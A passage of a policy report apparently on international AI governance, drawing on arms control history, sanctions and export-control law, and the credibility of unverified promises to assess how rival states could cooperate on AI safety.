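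The chemical weapons negotiators found a way around this problem. In August 1992 the Australia Group's members promised, in a statement outside the treaty, to review their export controls for the benefit of countries that complied with it. This gave developing countries an assurance while leaving the exporters their discretion, and the treaty was ready for signature five months later. Many developing countries have since complained that the exporters never fully kept the promise, which may help explain why they wanted binding rules in the biological talks.

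### Trump's AI verification proposal

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the biological weapons ban by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave few details. The offer was a surprise because the United States had stopped the protocol in 2001.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests that AI software could realistically translate and compare states' yearly declarations, then check them against public records of purchases, patents and research. If a laboratory that normally published a lot suddenly stopped, the software could flag it, and a human analyst would decide whether to ask the government for an explanation. The International Science Council also recommends using AI to analyze satellite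 images, as part of a system that would grade countries on a scale instead of finding them guilty or innocent.

Such a system would be good at reading the declarations, which is useful because hardly anyone reads them now. But 74 of the 113 governments that filed declarations in one recent year kept them restricted, so a system trained on the public ones would mostly monitor countries that had chosen to be open. It would also reveal little about a military laboratory that publishes nothing.

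Despite technical doubts about the proposal, scholars at the Carnegie Endowment saw it as a chance to draw a reluctant American government back into arms control, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. The Review itself proposes a voluntary one-year trial using open sources. Other governments would also want to know who ran the system. Russia and Iran would hardly accept findings from American software, and the United States would no doubt object to a Chinese version. CBW Events' reports on the August 2026 session mention no American text on the idea, though the delegates did much of their work in private.

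### Voting in the chemical weapons body

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) shows how such a body can work without a consensus rule. Its members first seek consensus on matters of substance. If they fail, the chair waits 24 hours to allow a last attempt at compromise, and then a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide. Challenge inspections are even easier to start. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours, so a suspect state and a few allies cannot block it.

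The members have outvoted powerful states. In June 2018, after Russia's Security Council veto had ended the investigation of the Khan Shaykhun attack, they voted 82 to 24, over Russian and Iranian opposition, to let the OPCW's own staff identify the culprits in chemical attacks. In 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, which Russia also opposed, but Russia stayed in the treaty after both defeats.

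The possibility of a vote may also make consensus easier to reach, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to bargain. In 2019 the members agreed without a vote to add the Novichok nerve agents, the type used in Salisbury, to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals. Russia had resisted at first, then won the addition of some chemicals it wanted listed.

Voting has limits, though. The votes on Syria established who was responsible but did not make its government give up its remaining chemicals. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the most impressive part of the voting system remained untested.

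The latest talks on AI weapons had no such way out. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, met to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The conference began with a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). A clear majority wanted a binding agreement by 2028. By the early hours of the last day, Russia had refused to accept even the word "negotiate", and the members settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) blames both governments, because the United States had also worked to weaken the text.

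### Voting, leaving and splitting up the agenda

An AI forum could avoid some of this by asking whose consent a particular rule needs. The United States and China own most of the computing power, so each can in practice veto a limit on frontier training, whatever the forum's rules. Iran has no such power, and the limit would work just as well without its approval, but a consensus rule would give Iran a veto too.

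Members could also decide procedural questions by majority from the start, including the agenda, the choice of chair and whether observers may speak. Russia has disputed all three in one or both of these forums. Majority voting also works well for bodies that only provide information. The United States voted against the membership of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the panel started work anyway, though it cannot make an American company open its laboratories.

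Western governments might regret majority voting on anything more. In the 1990s the United States wanted a consensus rule for the committee on technical aid, because developing countries would have controlled it under majority voting. An AI body open to all 193 UN members would probably vote for cheaper access to chips long before it voted for a pause in training. Two-thirds majorities would be safer if they could not oblige a state to spend money, share technology or admit inspectors without its consent.

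When a few states block a text, the others need another forum that can adopt it. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. The treaty took effect in 2014. China joined in 2020, but Russia and the United States have not.

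A similar manoeuvre worked less well for the ban on nuclear tests. India blocked the text in 1996, but the General Assembly then adopted it by a large majority. The negotiators had required 44 named states to ratify the ban before it took effect. India was one of them, so it could still block the ban after losing the vote, and the ban is still not in force. An AI agreement on safety testing could take effect with any reasonable number of members. A limit on training should wait for the United States and China to join, but not for any other state.

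An AI agreement also needs terms for withdrawal. The BWC lets a state withdraw on three months' notice. That leaves little time to respond to a biological programme, but it is a long time in a close AI race, so the other parties to a training limit would want the right to resume training as soon as one of them gave notice.

The most useful change would be to let members adopt each commitment when it is ready. The delegates in Geneva have written most of the rules for a scientific advisory body, but the body cannot start work while they argue about export licences. An AI forum could open an incident channel as soon as governments agree on what counts as an incident, and negotiate over chips separately.

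Poorer countries would have grounds to object. They tied the scientific body to the aid system because they expected rich countries would otherwise accept the body and neglect the aid. A side promise like the Australia Group's might satisfy them if it came with money and a deadline. It would do little for Iran or North Korea, whose main demands concern sanctions that no AI forum has the power to lift.

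## What sanctions and export controls allow

Members of an AI forum could do a lot together while sanctions remain in place. Officials may legally discuss AI risks with all four of the states considered here, and researchers may send those states almost anything already published. The law restricts cooperation that involves equipment, money, training or unpublished technical work.

A project must satisfy every set of rules that applies to it, so a UN exemption does not remove the need for an American export licence.

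| Rules | States they affect most | Who can give permission | Most useful exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council measures | North Korea; Iran, though Russia and China dispute this | A Council committee or, for some research, the cooperating government | Medical exchanges |
| US sanctions | Iran and North Korea; listed people and firms elsewhere | The Treasury | Published information, UN business |
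| EU sanctions | Russia, Iran and North Korea | Authorities in each member state | Travel to UN meetings |
| Export controls | All four | The exporting country's licensing agency | Published information, basic research, some work on standards |

### The Security Council's limits on science

In a 2006 resolution on Iran, one of those restored in September 2025, the Security Council asked governments to prevent the training of Iranians in subjects that would help the country's nuclear or missile programmes. This request does not cover most AI safety research.

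The rules on North Korea are much broader. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321* (2016) requires governments to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with anyone who represents the North Korean state or is officially sponsored by it, which in practice means nearly every scientist in the country. Medical exchanges are exempt. Work on nuclear science, aerospace or advanced manufacturing needs approval from the Council's sanctions committee, where any of the 15 members can object. In every other field, a government may go ahead if it decides that the activity won't help North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes and tells the committee in advance.

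AI safety mostly falls under this last rule. A government could in good faith approve a seminar on why chatbots give bad medical advice. It would have trouble approving a course on finding flaws in software, because North Korea uses the proceeds of hacking to help pay for missiles.

Another 2016 resolution requires governments to prevent specialised training of North Koreans that could help those programmes. EU law repeats the requirement, and the text reproduced by Better Regulation lists "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences" among the subjects covered. Since 2017 the Security Council has also banned nearly all exports of machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea, including computers.

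### American and European sanctions

The United States forbids most trade with Iran and North Korea, including services, unless an exemption or licence applies. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the Treasury that runs American sanctions, explains in *Cuban Assets Control Regulations, Sudanese Sanctions Regulations, and Iranian Transactions Regulations* that Congress has exempted "information and informational materials" from the president's main sanctions powers. OFAC has read the exemption as covering finished work, which left doubt about whether it also covered helping an author improve a manuscript.

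A general licence, a standing permission that requires no application, now covers most of that help. eCFR's *Authorized transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing* contains the current rule for Iran, which excludes the Iranian government. A note in OFAC's *General License G* confirms that Americans may do publishing work with the staff of Iranian academic and research institutions.

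Another general licence covers the official business of the United Nations. It applies to Iran, according to CustomsMobile's *Official business of certain international organizations and entities*, and to North Korea, according to OFAC's regulation of the same name. Both versions extend to the UN's employees, grantees and contractors. In 2022, OFAC's *Addition of General Licenses for the Official Business of the United States Government* added similar licences to many other sanctions programmes, along with licences for the US government's business.

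These licences don't cover all the bodies that work on AI safety. Neither the network of AI safety institutes nor the unofficial dialogues between scientists are part of the UN. American officials and UN staff therefore have more legal freedom to work with Iranians and North Koreans than the university researchers and non-profits that usually keep such contacts going.

American sanctions on Russia are mostly bans on dealing with listed people and companies, plus bans on particular kinds of trade. Since September 2024 Americans have needed permission to provide IT consulting or design services to anyone in Russia. The EU went further in October 2025, when it banned the supply of AI and high-performance computing services to Russian organisations and required prior authorisation for other services to the Russian government. A European institute that wanted to test a Russian ministry's model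 would probably need a licence and might not get one.

China's counter-sanctions also bar organisations and individuals in China from cooperating with certain foreign technology companies and a non-governmental organisation, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*. A Chinese scientist may therefore be unable to join a project that American law permits.

### Published and unpublished knowledge

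Export controls cover particular goods, software and technical knowledge, even when the destination country is under no sanctions. In the United States, they also apply to knowledge shared within the country, so showing controlled technology to a Chinese visitor in California counts as exporting it to China.

American rules do not cover published information or most basic research that scientists intend to publish. They also exempt an unpublished manuscript that an author sends to a journal's reviewers, if the author means to publish it. EU export controls have similar exceptions for basic research and for knowledge in the public domain.

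Standards work has a narrower exemption. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. In 2020 the department let American companies share some technology with Huawei, a Chinese company on the list, when they were writing technical standards together. Companies had been staying away from meetings that Huawei attended because they were not sure what they could say. The department later extended the exemption to other listed organisations but still does not cover the most sensitive technology.

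The exemption for published information makes it legal to share a published AI safety test almost anywhere, but good tests often have to stay secret. If testers publish their questions, developers can train models on the answers, and a high score then means little.

### The American rule of November 2026

A new American rule on renting computing power took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had reminded exporters that advanced chips for companies headquartered in China needed a licence (BIS, 2026). But a Chinese company could still rent American chips in another country's data centre.

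Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, explains how the rule closes this route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes, which include Russia, Iran and North Korea. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s.

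Testing a finished model usually takes far fewer chips than that, so the rule should leave room for most joint evaluations. But the limit seems to apply to all of a data centre's customers from those countries together, so a centre close to it might turn away even a small Chinese research group. The law firm's summary refers to "companies", which leaves it unclear how the rule treats a state laboratory or a university. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

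The rule also introduces a licence requirement for advanced chips going to five friendly countries, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before BIS filed the rule.

The same rule removed the only American export control specific to model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had introduced that control under the Biden administration for certain advanced models that developers keep private, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. The United States now has detailed rules about who may rent chips but no dedicated control on exporting models trained on them.

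According to BIS's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Treasury also leads the AI dialogue with China, so it could link the two if Trump wanted to trade chips for safety commitments.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) had proposed its own controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November. Exporters of anything on the draft list must already register with the ministry.

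China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI that writes and alters malicious code by itself and require licences to export AI that helps find software flaws, the ministry's spokesperson said. The draft would also ban exports of some technology for handling disease-causing microbes. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China would not allow exports of core technology from large models trained on the most sensitive national data.

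The draft's thresholds for AI models include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters and a ranking among the world's ten most capable models, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website or app. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this access would let companies such as DeepSeek keep expanding abroad while the government monitored transfers of the technology itself.

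China would thus control the export of some models just as the United States stopped doing so. But companies that release a model openly would get a nearly automatic licence, even though an open release cannot be undone. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and released models under the temporary rules. The registration system could become a safety check if the ministry asked for results of dangerous-capability tests before a release, but according to its announcement, it asks mainly about the exporter, the recipient, the technology, its intended use and its price.

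The draft is more helpful to researchers. It would also grant nearly automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards, and it would exempt anything already in the public domain.

### Four cases

The answers below assume an American or European partner and no special permission.

| Case | Usually allowed | Needs permission | Barred, or close to it |
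|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian official joins a UN expert panel | Membership and discussion | Unpublished controlled technology | Private payments from Americans if the official is under US blocking sanctions |
| An Iranian researcher reviews an AI safety paper | Unpaid review by a university scientist | Review by a government ministry's employee | Review by a military university under US blocking sanctions |
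| A safety institute gives test software to a Chinese body | Public software; most ordinary private software | Software for a body on the Entity List; sensitive biological know-how | Help for Chinese military intelligence |
| A government gives technical help to North Korea | Medical exchanges, under UN rules | Most other scientific cooperation; any American services outside UN or US government business | Computers; training that could help the nuclear or missile programmes |

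A Russian official's biggest problem may be getting a visa. The United States agreed in 1947 not to obstruct national representatives and UN experts travelling to UN headquarters, but in 2019 Russian delegates missed arms control meetings in New York because they had no American visas. Geneva is usually easier, because EU travel bans make exceptions for UN conferences and Switzerland has comparable obligations as a host. OFAC's *Iranian Government missions in the United States* authorises Iran's diplomats in New York to buy the goods and services they need for official work, which should help them take part in the UN's AI dialogue there in 2027.

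The Iranian reviewer's type of employer matters more than the subject of the paper. An editor would still have to check whether the university is on a sanctions list. Paying the reviewer even a small fee could be harder than arranging the review, because many banks refuse transfers to Iran.

The Chinese case depends on which body receives the software. The British AI safety institute has published its testing software, Inspect, so any Chinese institute can download it. Ordinary private software usually needs no American licence for China. But the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped host the scientists' 2024 meeting on red lines, has been on the Entity List since March 2025. A test that contains unpublished methods for growing a dangerous virus could need a licence whichever Chinese body received it. China's own draft ban might stop Chinese scientists from sending comparable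 material back.

The World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency that deals with patents, sent computers to North Korea's patent office around the start of 2012. The Security Council's sanctions committee found no breach, but outside reviewers criticised the agency for not consulting the committee first. Since the 2017 ban on electrical equipment, the agency would need the committee's approval to send computers. A telephone call about an AI accident involves no equipment or training, so these rules don't prevent one.

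### Excluding more than the law requires

Institutions sometimes turn away people they could legally work with. In May 2019, soon after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based publisher of computing research, told its editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers. American rules already exempted manuscripts sent for review. Chinese scientists protested, the Commerce Department clarified the rules, and the IEEE lifted its restriction within days.

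NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, made a similar mistake in the handbook it released on 23 March 2026. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the handbook linked to a Treasury search tool covering more lists than the conference had to follow. The wider lists included several Chinese technology companies. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that senior researchers resigned from conference roles and the China Computer Federation called for a boycott.

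The conference reversed itself after four days. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers. But an influential Chinese scientific association still refuses to count papers at the 2026 conference when it assesses scientists' work, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The legal error has thus given Chinese researchers a lasting reason to avoid a conference where much AI safety research appears.

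The corrected policy may still be too strict. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* bars anyone affiliated with a person or organisation on the Treasury's list of blocked parties, and describes peer review and publishing as prohibited "services". OFAC told the IEEE in 2004 that it needed no licence to peer review and edit papers from embargoed countries. That ruling concerned countries, not blocked parties, so the conference's lawyers have some reason for caution. The page also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, so it may not have been checked carefully.

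Iranian scientists waited much longer for the IEEE to relent. The IEEE began restricting services to its members in Iran in 2002, and OFAC's ruling on editing came more than two years later. American publishers then sued, and that December OFAC issued the general licence for publishing, which it was still explaining in *Guidance on Certain Publishing Activities* (2016). Unlike Chinese researchers, Iranians could not threaten a boycott that would hurt a conference, so the best-known reversals probably make the problem look easier to fix than it is.

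American organisations have an incentive to exclude people, because they can face a civil penalty of more than $370,000 for an unintentional sanctions violation but lose almost nothing by turning away one reviewer. A short official statement that a certain kind of safety work is legal would weaken that incentive with less effort than a new treaty. However, these incidents do not show how often institutions exclude people unnecessarily, because an editor who quietly leaves Iranians off a list of reviewers creates no public record.

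### An exemption or a reward

Governments could exempt AI safety cooperation from sanctions permanently, or offer it as a reward when a state changes its behaviour. They have tried both with Iran's airliners. American sanctions rules let OFAC license parts and services for civil aircraft safety case by case. The 2015 nuclear deal added a reward by allowing Iran to buy new planes. Iran Air ordered 180 jets from Airbus and Boeing, but only three, all from Airbus, had arrived by the time the United States left the deal in 2018 and cancelled the sales licences.

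The reward disappeared in a dispute unrelated to aviation. The safety exemption remained but did not do much good, since Iran kept flying an old fleet with a poor safety record. An exemption that requires an application for every part gives passengers little protection if officials are slow or suppliers are afraid to apply.

The Security Council's 2006 resolution on Iran made a better exemption for nuclear safety. It limited most technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. The next year, the agency's board stopped 22 of its 55 projects involving Iran and let the others continue. Keeping Iran's reactor safe also protected its neighbours across the Gulf. An older version of the American licence for UN business with Iran, in PocketLaw's *Official activities of certain international organizations*, names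 both the IAEA and the World Health Organization. No comparable agency exists to sort harmless AI projects from risky ones.

American sanctions have long exempted medicine for Iran, but patients there have still gone without some drugs because banks would not handle the payments. This problem should affect AI safety cooperation less, because sending a warning or a testing method costs little.

Supporters of the reward approach worry that a permanent exemption would give up bargaining power. They also fear that a sanctioned government would describe ordinary AI development as safety work, which is a real danger because safety research can improve a model considerably. Both concerns are strong when a state wants chips. The conditions for licensing some AI chips to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, already limit shipments to half of the product's American sales and require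 buyers to screen remote users. The United States could add a condition on safety testing and withdraw the licence if the buyer broke it.

The same concerns are weak when the other side mainly wants to know whom to call. Refusing to hear that an Iranian hospital's AI system has failed, or to tell Russia that an American model has escaped, would give neither government a reason to change its policies and would put people in the refusing country at risk. Incident reports, emergency contacts, unpaid peer review and discussions of testing methods should therefore be exempt from restrictions regardless of a state's conduct, while access to chips, computing power and funding should depend on it. Dangerous biological methods and hacking tools should stay controlled however the state behaves.

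The Treasury could issue a general licence for the exempt activities without waiting for Congress, though cooperation with North Korea would still require notice to the UN committee. China could make a similar change before it completes its list. The draft offers extra help with exports that support shared rules, technology and training among members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so that help is partly a reward for joining. If China offered the same terms to any institute working on AI safety, American researchers could benefit without their government joining.

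## What makes a promise believable without inspectors

A sanctions exemption can make it legal to work with a rival, but a government still has to decide whether to believe the rival's promises. Without inspectors, the government has to estimate how much the rival would gain by cheating, how much it would lose if caught, and how likely others are to catch it in time.

### When cheating does not pay

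Suppose a state gains G if it breaks a promise and nobody finds out in time, and loses L if somebody does. Let q be the chance of timely detection, and count keeping the promise as zero. A state that cheats can expect to gain (1 − q) × G and lose q × L, so cheating does not pay as long as

q ≥ G / (G + L)

If L is 10 and G is 1, a detection chance of about 9 percent is enough to make cheating a bad bet. If G is 90 instead, the chance has to be 90 percent. An intelligence service that catches one violation in five is therefore good enough in the first case but nearly useless in the second.

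Slow violations are easier to deter because outsiders get more chances to notice them. If rivals have a 30 percent chance each year of noticing work on a forbidden weapon, then q, the chance that they notice in time to respond, is 30 percent for a weapon that takes one year to build. For a weapon that takes three years, q is about 66 percent, provided that the rivals can still respond at the end of the third year.

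Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build in a dockyard that spies and reporters could watch, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear about a new one (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). Spies might miss a ship slightly over the weight limit, but the Admiralty thought they would notice a large excess. The same governments never agreed on limits for air forces, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers.

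Coe and Vaynman use a more elaborate model, in which a state can repeatedly try to arm, without being sure of success, while a rival tries to notice. They similarly find that rivals can make a deal without inspections only if outside monitoring is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. So a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden bombs matter less when a state already has 100.

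L depends on whether other governments are willing to act. If a cheat expects to lose 1 instead of 10 when caught, and G is still 1, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 9 percent to 50 percent. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the diplomatic process. The United States did challenge the Soviet Union over its radar near Krasnoyarsk, though it took six years to get an admission.

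The simple inequality also assumes that innocent states are never punished, but Iraq was invaded in 2003 over weapons that no longer existed. If a state that keeps its word still has a chance f of losing L, honesty is worth −fL instead of zero, and the condition becomes q ≥ (G + fL) / (G + L). With G at 1, L at 10 and a 20 percent chance of wrongful punishment, the minimum detection chance triples to 27 percent. Punishing states on thin evidence therefore weakens agreements, because it gives states less reason to comply.

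The most important omission is the harm to the party that kept its word, which punishing the cheat afterwards may not undo. Take two agreements, each with a G of 1, an L of 10 and a detection chance of 20 percent. A government that calculated correctly would keep both, but leaders misjudge risks, so suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the other side cheats anyway. If the honest party would lose 1 from undetected cheating under the first agreement and 500 under the second, its expected losses are 0.04 (5 percent × 80 percent × 1) and 20. A government that otherwise gained 2 from each agreement should sign the first and refuse the second, although the other side's incentives are the same in both.

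### What inspectors see besides cheating

A state can make its promise more believable by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals seldom do this because access that reveals cheating may also reveal how to attack. Suppose inspectors needed to visit at least ten sites to be confident that a country was complying, but more than six visits would reveal its air defences. No number of visits would satisfy both sides. In their model, if access carried no such danger, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could monitor each other closely enough to detect a violation immediately.

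In Iraq in the 1990s, the same security office was responsible for hiding weapons programmes and protecting Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq mostly obstructed inspections of places connected with Saddam's safety, and senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons.

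Recordings of Saddam's meetings support the point that a state may turn inspectors away even when it has no weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that the Iraq War would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. That is too confident, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998 and some officials wanted it for other reasons.

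Democracies have the same worry. In the early 1930s British officials opposed inspections partly because they would have shown the French how poorly prepared Britain was to defend France. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty, signed in 1987, relied on narrower access. At a Soviet missile plant, the Americans used a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both countries destroyed their existing intermediate-range missiles under the treaty, but the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a new banned missile.

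The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases, which critics called a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that easy access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets, so Iran might have rejected a stricter deal. The war that began in February 2026 makes Iran's fear of such access easier to understand.

Neutral inspectors can ease the conflict if both sides trust them to keep secrets, but the CIA's conduct in Iraq made that trust harder to build. Better satellites also help, because they raise q without requiring access to a site. In AI, the secrets at risk would include models, data and code. Baker and colleagues want verification to protect these, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that inspectors would often need physical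 access to data centres until better methods are ready.

### Costly signals and reversible steps

A government can also make itself more believable by doing something that would not be worthwhile for a government that planned to cheat. Political scientists call this a costly signal. Suppose that winning a neighbour's trust is worth 5 to any state. A peaceful state gives up only 2 by scrapping tanks built for an invasion, because it had little use for them, but an aggressor gives up 10. The peaceful state will scrap its tanks and the aggressor will not, so the neighbour learns which kind of state it is dealing with. Either state could give a speech about peace without losing anything, so a speech would not help the neighbour tell them apart.

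Mikhail Gorbachev sent such a signal in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Western governments could watch the divisions leave by train. The withdrawal included units trained to cross rivers under fire, which would be more useful in an attack than in defence.

Few governments will take that kind of risk early on. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that a state start with small steps, announce them in advance, and invite the other side to respond. It could go further if the other side reciprocated and reverse course if it did not. But when a step is easy to reverse, a state that plans to cheat can easily take it too.

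Another problem with reversible steps is that the right to resume protects both sides equally only if both can resume equally fast. The pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 shows this. President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union did the same, and the National Academies record that testing did not resume until 1961. The Soviet Union ended the pause that September, within two days of announcing its decision, with a long series of tests that it must have prepared in advance. The United States did not test in the atmosphere again until the following April. Neither government had broken a binding promise, since the American pledge had expired at the end of 1959.

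Reversing a step may also fail to bring the other side back. In 2023 the United States stopped sending Russia data and admitting Russian inspectors under New START, in response to what it called Russian violations. It kept to the treaty's limits on weapons and offered to restore everything else if Russia complied, according to the U.S. Department of State. Russia did not comply, and the treaty has since expired.

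### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, processing one message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took more than 12 hours, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013). In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to link their capitals by teletype. Each promised to keep its end of the line working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government (*Hot Line Agreement*, 1963). The line opened on 30 August 1963.

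Each side could test whether the line worked, but not how quickly a message reached the other side's leader. Neither had any reason to let its end fail, because it would have lost its own means of explaining a false alarm. G was therefore zero or less, and a promise with such a G needs no monitoring.

The difficulties came from how governments used the line. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) notes that the line was idle in the tense weeks before the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. During the war, Washington and Moscow exchanged 20 messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. But the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used the line to threaten military action, and President Lyndon Johnson responded by moving a fleet closer to Syria. In 1971, during a war between India and Pakistan, the American national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, sent a hotline message to "keep up the pressure" on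 Moscow.

None of this broke the hotline agreement, because neither government had promised to be truthful or calm. The hotline has lasted more than 60 years partly because the two sides promised so little.

A similarly narrow promise has outlived New START. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other before launching long-range missiles, and the State Department's 2025 report says the United States was still sending these notices. If Russia mistook an American test for an attack, the United States would be in danger too, so it would gain nothing by keeping a launch secret.

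### The 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere

In the late 1950s the superpowers tried to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how to monitor underground ones. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph. The United States wanted to send inspectors, but the Soviet Union rejected inspections as a form of espionage, according to *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain left most underground tests out of their test ban and finished the talks in less than a month. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, according to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*.

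The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty has no inspectors. The negotiators agreed that each side could rely on the monitoring systems it already had, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. American aircraft had picked up debris from the first Soviet bomb in 1949, and an explosion in the open air also produces a flash and a pressure wave. A country that cheated would therefore have run a high risk of detection for a small gain, since it could legally test most designs underground. Public anger about fallout gave governments another reason to comply. After the treaty took effect, fallout declined towards natural levels.

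The superpowers made the ban easy to monitor by exempting underground tests, the kind they most wanted to continue, and they went on to carry out hundreds of them. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit their arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. Some underground explosions leaked, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of letting debris cross its borders, but neither side left the treaty over this.

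Even an explosion in the open air can be hard to attribute. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion, over remote seas south of Africa. A White House panel thought it was probably something else, but many intelligence officials disagreed and suspected Israel or South Africa, both of which had joined the treaty. The American government has never publicly settled the question.

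### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

During the Cold War, American and Soviet crews often harassed one another at sea, for example by aiming their guns or steering into each other's path. Both governments came to fear that such an incident could start a war, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*. In May 1972 they agreed on rules of conduct. Their navies promised to use standard signals and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, shine searchlights at their bridges or hinder aircraft carriers launching planes, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. They also agreed to give several days' notice of dangerous activities, pass complaints through their naval attachés, and meet every year to review the agreement, as the Federation of American Scientists explains.

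The other crew witnessed every breach and could photograph it. A Soviet or American captain who broke the rules risked damaging his own ship, and the other navy could treat his country's ships the same way the next day. A single breach usually did little harm, so a navy could complain about it without abandoning the agreement.

The system faced a hard test in April 1980, a few months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States accused Soviet forces of repeated violations against the *Harlan County*, a landing ship that was observing their exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the proper place to complain, and that the Soviet Union might use a postponement to claim that the agreement needed renegotiating (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth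 Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The Americans attended the meeting but skipped the lavish outings.

In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that patterns of Soviet harassment stopped after the Americans raised them at these meetings. He also acknowledged that the United States had changed how its pilots approached Soviet bombers, which makes his account more believable even though he was praising his own navy's agreement.

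The agreement worked less well when the two governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed. The Americans said they were exercising a right of passage. The *Yorktown* reported minor hull damage and two unusable missiles, according to Aceves in *Diplomacy at Sea*. Everyone could see what had happened, but the governments still disagreed about who was in the wrong.

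Aircraft have caused trouble too, including a Russian jet's barrel roll around an American plane and low passes over a destroyer. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, called these incidents "rare hiccups" in a 44-year-old accord. The war in Ukraine has since strained the agreement much more.

The United States and China made a similar arrangement in 1998, with annual talks but no signalling system, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Three years later, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. Regular talks between officers had not prevented the crash, though better signals might not have either.

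### The 1991 withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons

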